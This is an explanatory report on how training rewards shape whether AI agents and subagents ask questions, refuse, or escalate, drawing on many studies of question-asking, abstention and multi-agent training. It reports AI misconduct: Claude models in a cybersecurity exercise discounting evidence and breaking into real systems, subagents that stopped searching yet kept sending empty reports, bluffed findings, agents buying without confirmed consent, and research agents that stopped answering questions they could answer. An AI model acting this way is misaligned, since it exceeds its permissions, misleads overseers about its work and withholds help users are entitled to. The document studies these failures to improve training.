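Developers can also reward a refusal without knowing whether the question has an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave models 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. A quarter of the math problems in training were unanswerable.

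They trained two newer models and tested them on altered competition problems like those in the hallucination tax study. In one version of the training, the refusal rate rose from 5.5% to 78.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 40.6% to 82.0% for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. MiMo had already been through reinforcement learning when its 40.6% rate was measured, so such training doesn't always leave a model's refusal rate near zero. There is no figure from before that earlier training, so it may still have made MiMo less willing to refuse.

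Most of the new refusals replaced wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, while its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. MiMo's scores on two math competitions rose, but Qwen3-4B's fell by about 7 points each. Wang and colleagues suspect the drop occurred because their training data was worse than the data Qwen3's developers had used.

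*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and that moderate rewards reduce accuracy only slightly, particularly in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards the model for the quality of the clarification it offers after refusing. This brings a refusal closer to a useful question, because the user learns what the model needs.

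### A model that had never asked

In the clarification experiment by Li and colleagues, by contrast, the model never asked questions at the start, so the rewards could not make it ask less. The main test used questions about financial reports, and about 16% of those questions were ambiguous.

The researchers trained four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model to separate the effects of their two added rewards, one for informative questions and one for asking at the right time.

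| Rewards | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Plus informative questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Plus asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

When rewarded only for answer quality, the model largely failed to learn to ask questions. It asked more when other rewards were added, and most of that increase came from the reward for timing. Without the timing reward, its questions also failed about twice as often. In one common failure, the model wrote a question and then made up the user's reply instead of waiting for one.

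The improvement came with many needless questions. Out of 1,000 test questions, about 160 would be ambiguous. The model trained on answers alone would ask about 14 of these, plus 29 clear ones. With all three rewards, it would ask about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. It would thus catch 126 more ambiguities but ask 189 more needless questions. That is worthwhile if a needless question is less than two-thirds as bad for the user as a missed ambiguity.

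The method didn't always produce many false alarms, however. When Li and colleagues used it on a different model, Gemma-2-9B, the model asked on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. They ran each version once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Before any extra training, the original Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification on 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones when its prompt let it choose between asking and answering. It asked fairly often but was bad at choosing when. It stopped asking after supervised training on about 1,300 example conversations, even though the examples were meant to teach clarification. If the prompts were similar enough to compare, this training removed the behavior before reinforcement learning began, and rewarding good answers then did little to bring it back.

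### A model that already asked

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game comes closest to directly testing whether rewards make a model stop asking questions. Before GRPO training, their model already asked a question in every ambiguous case and never in a clear one. They then trained it with GRPO in five runs, with the 0.1-point penalty for each question.

In all five runs, the model kept asking at least one question when the customer's request was ambiguous. In one run, though, it stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training cases. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more.

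The scoring didn't favor dropping second questions, because one that resolved the ambiguity still raised the score by more than the penalty for asking it. But only about 9% of the training cases needed more than one question, so the model had few chances to learn the value of a second one. Once the model stopped asking second questions, GRPO had none to reward, which could explain why the behavior didn't return, although the researchers didn't test this.

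The experiment was also unusually favorable to asking. The model lost a point for a wrong answer, and the simulated customer always replied accurately. The model could also see a list of the items the customer might mean. In a clear case the list had only one item, so the model didn't have to work out whether its first question was needed. The result shows that a small penalty for asking doesn't necessarily stop a model from asking, but rewarding completion without penalizing wrong answers could have a larger effect on asking.

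### A model that stopped answering

In a study of research agents, scoring wrong and missing answers equally had the opposite effect to that in the hallucination tax study. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One reward gave partial credit for answers that shared words with the correct one, and 0 for either a completely wrong answer or a missing one.

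During training, the model's overall score dropped sharply because it answered fewer questions, though the answers it gave were about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues argue that the model learned not to answer because this was easier and training penalized a missing answer no more than a wrong one.

That explanation is incomplete, because this scoring still favors answering, as in the proof by Kalai and colleagues. This model could answer a good share of the questions correctly, so it gave up a substantial reward when it stopped answering. Training had become unstable and was no longer moving toward the highest-scoring behavior.

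The prompt also affected whether training was stable. With a reward that gave credit only for exact answers, training was stable when the prompt let the model go straight to searching or answering. When the prompt required written reasoning after each new piece of information, training with the same reward collapsed, and the model came to say it couldn't answer questions it was capable of answering. Wrong and missing answers both scored 0 in all of these setups, so nobody could have predicted from that alone which models would stop answering.

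Subtracting 0.1 for giving no answer and another 0.1 for not searching prevented the collapse under the partial-credit reward. The 7-billion-parameter model's average share of exactly correct answers rose from 39.1% to 42.9%. Calculating which behavior a reward favors is still useful, but a developer also has to check what the model is learning during training. Counting refusals is not enough, because this model's refusals had little to do with whether a question was answerable, and many were false alarms.

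### Anthropic's cybersecurity test incidents

Experiments on small models don't show whether something similar happens in the systems people use. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident.

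The models mostly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, or assumed that a real target was part of the exercise, and carried on. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, which Anthropic at first found encouraging. But when researchers reran that model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. It recognized this and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness kept the task running. It tried to give up seven more times and also broke into outside systems. The model was willing to stop, at least at first, but its escalation channel didn't work.

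The assessment looked for causes in training and found no single root cause. It focused on biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes for the models examined, but they didn't become more common as reinforcement learning went on. That counts against the idea that rewards for finishing tasks were steadily teaching the models to ignore warning signs.

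Anthropic names one training decision as a likely contributor. It had built some training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. These tasks resemble the unanswerable math problems in the hallucination tax study. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, one with these tasks and one without. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably made the model worse.

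A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through its training and continued with a wider range of such alignment tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy's score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model's fell only to 4.1. Ordinary training after that point therefore reduced biased reasoning, but by less than training that also rewarded the model for stopping. It looks more like ordinary training failed to teach good behavior than that it removed good behavior the model already had.

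The released version of Mythos 5 also differed in that its rewards penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. A penalty like this could make a model less willing to check whether it has permission to continue. But Anthropic introduced it at the same time as it removed the other tasks, and the assessment doesn't attribute any effect to it. The evidence linking the incidents to penalties for asking, or to completion rewards in general, is therefore only suggestive. To test the link, Anthropic would have to train two versions that differ only in the penalty and compare how often each stops to ask.

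## Whether subagents learn silence towards the agents above them

The training experiments so far involved a single model that could answer, ask or refuse. A subagent works for an orchestrator instead of a user, which changes who can answer its questions, who receives the reward, and whether a question can reach a person.

An orchestrator is in some ways an ideal listener, because it can reply within seconds and doesn't get annoyed, so a needless question uses little more than some computing. But it may know no more than the subagent does. If a subagent asks which date format the user prefers, the orchestrator can pass the question up or pick a format itself. If it picks one, the subagent has escalated and received an answer, but nobody has asked the user, the only person who knew the right one.

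Extra layers make this more likely. By default, Claude Code lets subagents launch their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation, according to Anthropic's documentation. If each agent passes on 80% of the questions it can't answer, a question from the third layer has to get past three agents and reaches the user only about 51% of the time (0.8³).

When developers train subagents on a team's work, the reward usually depends on the team's result. Suppose a job has five parts that must all be right, and four of the subagents each succeed 80% of the time. The fifth is right one time in three if it guesses and always right if it asks. The team succeeds 14% of the time if the fifth subagent guesses and 41% if it asks. Even when it asks, the team still fails 59% of the time because of another subagent's mistake. Training would therefore favor asking on average, but detecting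 the benefit would take many attempts.

### Whether a subagent can ask a question

In Claude Code, Claude asks the user questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the tool pauses Claude's work until an answer comes back, however long that takes. Ordinary subagents don't have it. As of late November 2026, Claude Code removed the tool from them even if a developer had listed it among their tools. The exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits its parent's whole conversation and tools.

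An ordinary subagent can still contact the agent that launched it. It normally runs in the background and keeps a general messaging tool that it can use while it works. It can also stop and put its question in its final report. Claude can then answer and resume the subagent with its full history. This may not work with two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, which can finish without giving Claude the identifier it needs to resume them.

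Permission prompts from subagents reach the user, and Claude Code names the subagent that is asking. But a subagent that misunderstands which customers to include in a report may never do anything that needs permission.

OpenAI's Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide from mid-2026, a subagent's approval requests can reach the user in an interactive session. If nobody is there to approve an action, the action fails and the parent agent receives the error. The guide describes no tool for asking the user an open question from a subagent. OpenAI's later developer documentation lists tools for creating, messaging, waiting for and interrupting subagents. The main agent combines their work and writes the final response, so any doubt a subagent raises reaches the user only if the main agent includes it.

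Codex also has an experimental feature that gives each row of a spreadsheet to a separate subagent. Each subagent must report a result exactly once, and Codex marks the row with an error if it doesn't. The developer can specify the fields of that result. If none of the fields allows for reporting a problem, a subagent that is unsure about its row must either fill them in anyway or cause an error.

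OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through chat apps, gives its question tool to the main session but not to subagents. A software library from Vstorm lets a subagent ask its parent a question and wait for the answer. The parent sees that the task is waiting and must reply before the subagent can continue.

Most of these subagents therefore have some way to escalate to the agent above them, but they usually cannot ask a person directly. When a subagent doesn't ask the user, it is often because the designer of the harness gave it no way to do so, not because the model learned not to ask.

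### How Kimi K2.5 learned to use subagents

Few companies have published how they train an orchestrator. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describes the training of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that can split a task among many subagents working at once. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finish + performance.

The performance term scores the final result. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for launching subagents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. But an orchestrator could earn that reward by launching many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the finish term rewards it for subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the performance term remains.

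Whether the finish term discourages escalation depends on what counts as finishing. The Kimi Team defines it as the "successful completion of assigned subtasks", which suggests that a subagent that stops and reports a missing password hasn't finished. But in describing the reward, the team doesn't explain who judges success or how to score a report of being blocked. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) reads the term as rewarding subagents for reaching the end of their run. On that reading, a subagent that reported being blocked would count as finished.

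The difference matters only while λ₂ is above zero. As an invented example, suppose λ₂ is 0.2, a correct final result is worth 1, and one of five subagents reports that it is blocked. If the report doesn't count as finishing, the finish term falls from 0.2 to 0.16. The orchestrator still gains if reporting the block raises the chance of a correct result by more than 4 percentage points. Once λ₂ reaches zero, any improvement is enough. The finish term therefore acts like a small penalty for each blocked subtask, which disappears as training goes on.

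This penalty applies to the orchestrator, not the subagents. The Kimi Team froze the subagents during training because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show whether each subagent did its job. Since this training didn't change the subagents, it can't have taught them to stay silent.

It could still have changed what the orchestrator asks of them. An orchestrator that is rewarded for finished subtasks has a reason to hand out clear, manageable ones, which would reduce the need for questions. It also has a reason to write instructions that lead subagents to return work that only looks finished. The performance term discourages such instructions when a hidden problem spoils the final result.

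A time limit adds another pressure. The Kimi Team measures the length of each attempt in "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each batch. Suppose four subagents take 10 steps each and a fifth takes 20. If one of the faster ones spends 5 more steps clearing up a doubt, the batch still takes 20 steps, but if the slowest one does, the batch takes 25. A subagent with time to spare can therefore ask a question without lengthening the attempt, much as most calls at Toyota cause no loss of production.

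The frozen subagents came from earlier versions of Kimi's model. The Kimi Team also trained the model on agentic tasks with rewards for correct outcomes, so its subagents may have learned to guess while working alone. Nobody has published a measurement of whether they did.

### Training subagents together with the main agent

Some developers train both the main agent and its subagents. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, introduced LEAD-RL, a method in which one model plays the main agent and all its subagents. They trained the model to answer hard research questions by searching the web, and rewarded the agents only if their final answer was correct.

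The simplest way to share that reward is to give every subagent the team's advantage. This can reinforce a misleading report if the main agent corrected it, or discourage a useful report if the main agent ignored it. In LEAD-RL, another language model therefore labels each subagent's report as helpful, harmful or neutral. A helpful report can't receive a negative advantage, and a harmful one can't receive a positive advantage. A neutral report gets the team's advantage.

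The label for an honest failure matters most for escalation. The judge's instructions list "a cautious failed search" as neutral, so a subagent that reports it couldn't find the answer gains if its team succeeds and loses if its team fails. Helpful reports are protected from a team's failure, but a report of a failed search isn't, even though the team may well fail because the information was missing.

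LEAD-RL can still make honesty more attractive by making bluffing less attractive. Suppose half of the attempts at a question succeed, so that the advantage is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. If a subagent admits that it found nothing, the team succeeds half the time, for an average of 0. If it bluffs, it is right one time in three. The main agent catches 30% of the wrong bluffs and succeeds anyway. With shared credit, a bluff averages

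0.333 + 0.2 − 0.467 = +0.07,

so training slightly favors it. LEAD-RL changes the middle term to zero, because a confident false report is harmful even if the team recovers. The average becomes −0.13, and training favors admitting failure. (The method also scales these advantages, which doesn't change their signs.)

The researchers compared several versions of the training on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web searches. All versions started from the same model, which had learned from examples. The neutral column in the table covers everything that received neither of the other two labels.

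| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Neutral reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 60.0% |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 61.4% |
| Both, with shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 65.0% |
| Both, with LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 58.6% |

With shared credit, helpful reports fell from 27.1% before training on final results alone to 21.2% after it, which suggests that such training can make subagents less informative to the agent above them. Most of the decline was matched by a rise in neutral reports, a category that includes cautious failures, unsupported guesses and duplicated work. Because cautious failures weren't counted separately, it is unclear whether subagents became more or less willing to admit that they found nothing.

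Zhang's survey may explain why evidence on escalation is scarce. It divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to launch subagents, whom to give work to, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to stop. Among 84 sources up to May 4, 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop. Only two sources had a training signal for individual messages, and only one of those estimated how the result would have changed without a given message. Both gaps matter for escalation, because a subagent's question is an individual message and stopping when blocked is one form of the decision to stop. One researcher selected the sources, and the survey isn't meant to be exhaustive, so other methods may exist.

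### Searchers that stopped searching

The closest evidence that subagents can lose a useful behavior comes from an experiment on searching. In *MultiAgent-OPD*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a team in which one small model, with 4 billion parameters, plays every role. A Leader splits up a question, Searchers look up the parts and write reports, and an Answerer gives the final answer.

In one version of the training, the Searchers' advantage depended only on whether the team's final answer was correct. The researchers tested this version on the same 1,000 questions throughout training.

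| Training step | Attempts with no search | Attempts with a final answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the Searchers stopped searching. The team didn't search once in 20,000 attempts on the final test, but more than 99% of attempts still contained subtasks and reports. The Leader kept assigning searches, and the Searchers kept reporting back without doing any. The team averaged 17.8% correct over seven sets of questions, compared with 28.6% before any training.

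A manager who saw only the share of finished jobs would have thought the training a great success, and someone who counted reports would have noticed nothing wrong either. Toyota's managers face the same difficulty when a production line is quiet, except that here the reports kept coming after they had lost their content.

Skipping searches was the worse choice on these questions, since overall accuracy fell. At step 300 the team answered in only half of its attempts, but about 52% of those answers were correct. At step 400 it almost always answered, and only 22% of its answers were correct. The training reward may have favored guessing more than the test did, because in training the Answerer could offer five answers and the team scored if any of them was right, while on the test it could offer only one. The training may also have become unstable, as it did for the research agents in the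 previous section that stopped answering.

Searching differs from escalating because a search engine always returns something, while a question may get no answer. Searchers were also told to search, and they could only search or write a summary, so they couldn't ask the Leader anything. The researchers tested one small model and didn't isolate the cause of the collapse.

But searching and asking both take up steps that a subagent could otherwise use to finish, and both help only if somebody later uses the information. In this experiment, neither a reward for the final answer nor a small bonus to the Leader for search activity preserved searching, even though the model searched in nearly every attempt at the start. Asking is probably easier to lose, since models do it less often to begin with and training has fewer chances to reward it.

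When Sun and colleagues instead trained the Searchers to imitate a version of the model that already searched well, the team of agents kept searching, about five times per question, and answered 38.7% of the test questions correctly. Training subagents and a Leader together therefore does not inevitably cause the collapse.

### Orchestrators that don't respond

People stop calling for help when nobody comes, and a subagent can likewise learn during training to stop asking if its orchestrator never answers. How well orchestrators respond to requests for help therefore matters as much as what subagents learn.

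Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, compared Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with and without parallel subagents on 354 programming tasks. Allowing subagents did not reliably help. The change in the share of tasks solved ranged from a loss of 11.9 percentage points to a gain of 2.3, while the agents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens. On small, well-defined repairs to existing software, Claude Code solved 83% of tasks alone and 59% with subagents.

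In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent assigned the program's commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them to return, assuming they had up to two hours. Two subagents reported back, at about 22 and 27 minutes, but the main agent took no further action. At the deadline, the harness stopped the other 18, five of which had already written code. The main agent never checked what was missing or tested the pieces together, and the program passed only 92 of 440 tests.

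None of these subagents is known to have asked for help. But one that got stuck at minute 22 couldn't have told its main agent, which was waiting for the whole batch. A subagent that learned from many runs like this would have no reason to stop and ask, and would do better to write some code before the deadline, because that code might count toward the result. The researchers grouped the failures they saw into 28 patterns, which cover the main agent's planning, its supervision of subagents and the merging of their work, so subagents alone shouldn't be blamed when information doesn't get through.

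In an older study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) directly counted failures to communicate. They developed MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure, and used it to label records from several multi-agent systems. In the later version of the paper, failing to ask for clarification made up about 7% of the failures, and withholding information less than 1%. In one case of withholding, a supervising agent told another agent to log in with an email address. The second agent had read in the documentation that it needed a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and the login failed.

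Agents seem to knowingly withhold information only rarely, which fits the view that they more often fail to notice a problem than suppress it. But people can label a failure as withholding only if the record contains the information that the agent withheld. If an agent fills a gap with a guess and never mentions it, the failure may be labeled as something else, such as wandering off the task. The counts also cover only systems from 2025 or earlier, most of which relied on instructions rather than on training the agents as a team.

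### Copying what a teammate does

Subagents might also learn to stay silent without any training if they see others guess without being penalized, much as workers learn from what happens to a colleague who pulls the cord. This is a conjecture. Many subagents have little chance to copy each other. An ordinary subagent in Claude Code, for example, starts with a fresh context and doesn't see the main conversation. Copying is more likely in teams whose members exchange messages, or where the orchestrator gives one agent's work to the next as an example.

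### An experiment on subagents and their questions

No published experiment appears to have measured how often subagents escalate before and after training on completion alone. The evidence comes from single agents, searches and the quality of reports, each of which differs from subagent escalation in some important way.

A direct experiment would start with a model that already asks its orchestrator sensible questions. Researchers would give it subtasks from larger jobs, half of them missing a fact that the orchestrator knows but the subagent can't find or easily guess. They would train copies of the subagent with a reward only for the correctness of the final result. The orchestrator would answer questions from some copies and ignore questions from others. It would be kept frozen at first, so that any change came from the subagent.

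At regular points in training, the researchers would test every copy with an orchestrator that does answer questions. They would measure the recall and precision of the subagent's questions. They would also check whether its final reports mentioned the gaps it hadn't resolved, because a subagent could stop asking questions and still be honest about its guesses. Each version would need several training runs, since even in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's simple shopping game, one run in five turned out differently from the rest.

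After each test, the researchers could show the subagent its own work and ask whether anything had been missing. If the subagent can name the missing fact but didn't ask about it during the test, it has learned to stay silent. If it can't name the fact, it didn't notice the gap, and a more welcoming orchestrator won't help.

If recall fell only in the copies whose questions went unanswered, the cause would be the orchestrator's failure to answer, and developers could fix it by making orchestrators respond during training. If recall also fell where the orchestrator answered, the shared reward would be a likely cause, because it makes the value of one good question hard to detect. The researchers could check this by repeating the training with a reward for each subagent's own part of the job. They could then train the orchestrator too and see whether it learns to answer questions or to write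 instructions that keep subagents from asking them.

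## Ways to discourage careless alarms without discouraging honest ones

Some alarms and questions waste people's time, but there are gentler ways to reduce them than punishing everyone who turns out to be wrong. Rules differ in who bears the consequences of an unnecessary alarm, whether those consequences are known beforehand, and whether they depend on how the alarm turned out or on what the person knew when raising it.

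A reprimand penalizes the worker because the alarm was false, and the worker learns how severe the penalty is only afterward. The fee that Takáts proposed for bank reports also falls on the sender, but the bank knows the amount in advance and pays it for every report, warranted or not. On Toyota's assembly lines, the company bears the expense of alarms by employing team leaders who have time to answer them.

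### Why outcomes are a poor guide

The firm in the earlier example lost 1 from a false alarm and 50 from a miss, so it wanted to hear about anything with more than a 2% chance of being real. Suppose a careful worker there raises 100 alarms that each have a 10% chance of being real, and a careless worker raises 100 that each have a 1% chance. On average, the careful worker raises 90 false alarms and the careless worker raises 99.

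A supervisor who penalizes false alarms would punish the careful and careless workers almost equally, even though the careful worker's alarms gain the firm 410 (10 × 50 − 90) and the careless worker's lose it 49 (50 − 99). A supervisor who judged each alarm by what the worker had seen at the time would penalize none of the careful worker's alarms and all of the careless worker's, including the one that happened to catch a real defect.

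A charge that depends on the outcome can still work if it is small enough, such as the earlier penalty of 0.02 for a worker who loses 1 from a miss. A flat fee of 0.02 on every alarm gives the same 2% threshold, so the size of the charge matters more to an honest worker than whether it depends on the outcome. But the flat fee is more practical, because nobody has to decide in hindsight whether an alarm was justified.

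Training can also reward an AI model's questions based on their outcomes. In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) trained models to ask for missing context when answering questions about images. For example, a model may need to know where a photo was taken to tell whether it dates from the first or second half of the year. One part of the reward added 0.5 points if the reply to the model's question changed its answer and subtracted 0.3 if it didn't.

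If that score alone decided whether to ask, the model would gain from asking only when a reply had more than a 37.5% chance of changing its answer (0.3/0.8). A model that was 70% sure of its guess would not ask, because the reply would probably confirm it. Cao and colleagues avoided this by training the decision to ask separately, on examples labeled by whether the necessary context was missing, so the score for a changed answer affects only what the model asks.

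### A price for each question

Somebody has to choose the size of a fee, and the right size varies from user to user. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant to adapt to whatever price its instructions stated. It received questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. It could guess, give both answers, or ask which team the user meant. Its reward was

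accuracy − α × questions − β × words,

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the price of a question and β is the price of each word in the answer. Leaving aside the length of the answer, asking is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. If a question would raise accuracy from 50 to 80, the assistant should ask at a price of 20 but not at a price of 40.

After training, a model with 9 billion parameters asked a question in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when the penalty was 2 points per question, and 18% when it was 20. It also adjusted to penalties that it had not seen in training. Stating the penalty worked less reliably on a model without this training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% of conversations to 50%.

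The researchers also avoided rewarding lucky guesses by running each question many times with different intended meanings and averaging the reward for each course of action. Guessing the men's team scores well if the user meant the men's team, but training judged the guess by its average score over both meanings. This is close to judging a decision by what the assistant knew at the time. A manager reviewing a single false alarm can't average in this way, because they see only one outcome.

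The assistant was worse at choosing which questions to stop asking. When the penalty for asking rose from 0 to 20, only about half of its changes on general-knowledge questions were right, so some of the questions it dropped may still have been worth asking.

If the penalty for asking a question is larger than the most a question can gain, the agent again learns not to ask. In the earlier eight-attempt example, an answered question raised the chance of success from one third to 1. If success is worth 1 and the penalty is more than 0.67, the best policy is to guess every time.

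Setting the penalty for asking too high may also be harder to undo than setting it too low, because GRPO can't reward questions that the model has stopped asking. Berant and colleagues drew the penalty for each conversation at random from a set that included zero, so the assistant kept asking questions during training.

### A budget for calls for help

A developer may find it easier to say how many calls for help people can answer than to choose a penalty for each call. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, calculated the penalty from such a limit. Their agent did household tasks in a text simulation, where it had to find objects from ambiguous hints and a person might move things around. At each step, a separate model decided whether to let a better model take over. Success earned 1 point, failure earned 0, and each call for help subtracted r points.

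To set r, the researchers first recorded what happened when help arrived at random points in the training tasks. They could then calculate, for any value of r, which calls for help were worth making and how many to expect. This let them adjust r until the expected number fit the budget before training the helper. Testing each new value took only minutes and required no further calls for help.

The table shows results on the harder of two kinds of task.

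| When the agent got help | Tasks completed | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
| At random | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| High price | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Middle price | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Low price | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

With the middle penalty for each call, the agent got most of the benefit of constant help with about an eighth of the calls. Raising the penalty from middle to high saved about 24 calls over the 40 test tasks, but the agent completed six fewer tasks. The increase is worthwhile only if avoiding a call is worth more than a quarter of a completed task. The test had only 40 tasks, and the results for the middle and low penalties differed by a single task.

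Min and colleagues also tried a simple alarm threshold, which called for help whenever the estimated chance of success fell too low. With about one call per task, the agent completed 42.5% of tasks, slightly fewer than when help came at random. A call helped briefly, but then the weaker model took over again, ran into trouble and triggered another call. The threshold rule only weighs a single call against not calling, while an agent that can call repeatedly also has to consider whether getting help now will prevent later calls.

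The budget in this study is an average, not a strict limit. With the low penalty per call, the calculation predicted 1.1 calls per task, but the helper made 2.2. A strict limit would keep the number down, but an agent that had used its last question on a small doubt could not ask about a serious problem.

### Charging whoever was unclear

An agent often has to ask a question because someone gave it poor instructions. *Clarification as Supervision* (Gkountouras and Titov, 2025) penalizes the model that caused the question. A small model described an image, and a larger, text-only model used the description to solve a math problem. If something was missing, the larger model could ask a frozen copy of the small model about it. The small model earned 1 point if the larger model answered correctly without a clarification, 0.7 points if it answered correctly with one, and 0 if it answered incorrectly.

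The 30% discount for asking couldn't teach the model that asked the questions to stay silent, because the researchers kept that model frozen. They trained only the describing model, and only on its first description, and it learned to include what its reader would need.

With one of the describing models, average accuracy over seven sets of problems rose to 43.4%, compared with 40.3% after training that rewarded only correct answers. The larger model couldn't ask questions in these tests. When it could, it asked for clarification on 29% of problems in one set instead of 41%, and on 30% instead of 50% in another. In the first set, the remaining questions also seemed to matter more, since blocking them lowered accuracy on those problems by 14.2 points, compared with 11.4 points after the simpler training.

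The same discount would discourage questions if it were applied to the model that asks. In the earlier calculation from *Asking What Matters*, by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), asking was worthwhile only if the coding agent got answers on more than 61% of tasks. With a 30% discount for asking, it would need answers on more than 87%.

A developer could use the same idea for subagents by giving the orchestrator 0.7 points, and the subagent full credit, whenever the subagent had to ask about a vague assignment. The orchestrator would then have a reason to write clearer assignments. But it might also learn to forbid questions, which would earn it more points if guessing succeeded more than 70% as often as asking did.

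### Rewarding questions that people can answer

A penalty for each question applies equally to good and bad ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model to ask good questions for the coding agent. Its reward had four equal parts. The questions had to ask for information missing from the task description, avoid being so generic that they would suit any task, ask for things the user could supply, and focus on the information that most affects success, especially error messages. A set of questions that failed one part got no credit for the later ones.

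It was crucial that the user could answer the questions. A user can usually paste in an error message but probably doesn't know the order in which a program's internal components run. With all four parts, the model asked 3.0 questions per task and the agent solved 36.8% of tasks. With GPT-5 asking the questions, the figures were 5.1 questions and 35.6%. When the researchers removed the part about answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4%, barely more than the 22.4% it solved with no questions. They think unanswerable questions did harm by filling the agent's context with useless material.

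The model could also stay silent when it had nothing useful to ask. On one task, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, while the trained model asked none. The researchers regard this as a by-product of penalizing poor questions rather than an explicitly learned policy.

Only about 37% of even the trained model's questions could be answered from the full task description. A developer who treated the rest as false alarms and penalized them heavily could have suppressed questioning that raised the agent's success rate by nearly two-thirds. But the full description is only a stand-in for what a user knows, so real users might be able to answer more or fewer of the questions.

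### A bonus that didn't work

Simply rewarding agents for asking may have no effect. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make bookings for a simulated customer and replaced some of the customer's sentences with "[inaudible]". In one experiment, they added 0.1 to the reward for any attempt to repair a gap, such as asking for the missing information. In another, they gave the bonus only if the agent recovered a missing detail. Neither bonus made repairs more common or raised success on 100 new tasks.

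The bonuses provided little training signal. Under GRPO, a bonus has no effect when every attempt in a group earns it or none does. The broader bonus gave a signal different from the ordinary task reward in only 6.6% of groups, and the narrower one in 1.9%. More than a third of the broader bonus's awards went to routine questions asked after the customer's opening message. In the successful HiL-Bench training, by contrast, every task had at least three gaps to ask about. Each bonus experiment was a single short run with a small model, so a larger bonus or longer training might have worked.

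A prompt that told these agents to ask customers to repeat themselves made them ask five times as often after a gap, but hardly changed their success. Bao and colleagues then returned to points in the conversations where a detail seemed to have been lost and tried different continuations. Asking the customer once to repeat the message at those points recovered 41% of the benefit of restoring it, or 25% in the cases whose labels passed a later check. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%.

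The study also includes a clear case of training discouraging a useful question. In a set of retail tasks, the reward checked only the final state of the store's database. When the customer's "yes" was inaudible, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with customers whose words always came through, it went ahead 78% of the time in the same situation. The reward penalized neither asking again nor acting without permission. A developer could address this by scoring any unconfirmed purchase as a failure, rather than adding a bonus for asking.

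### An option to stop

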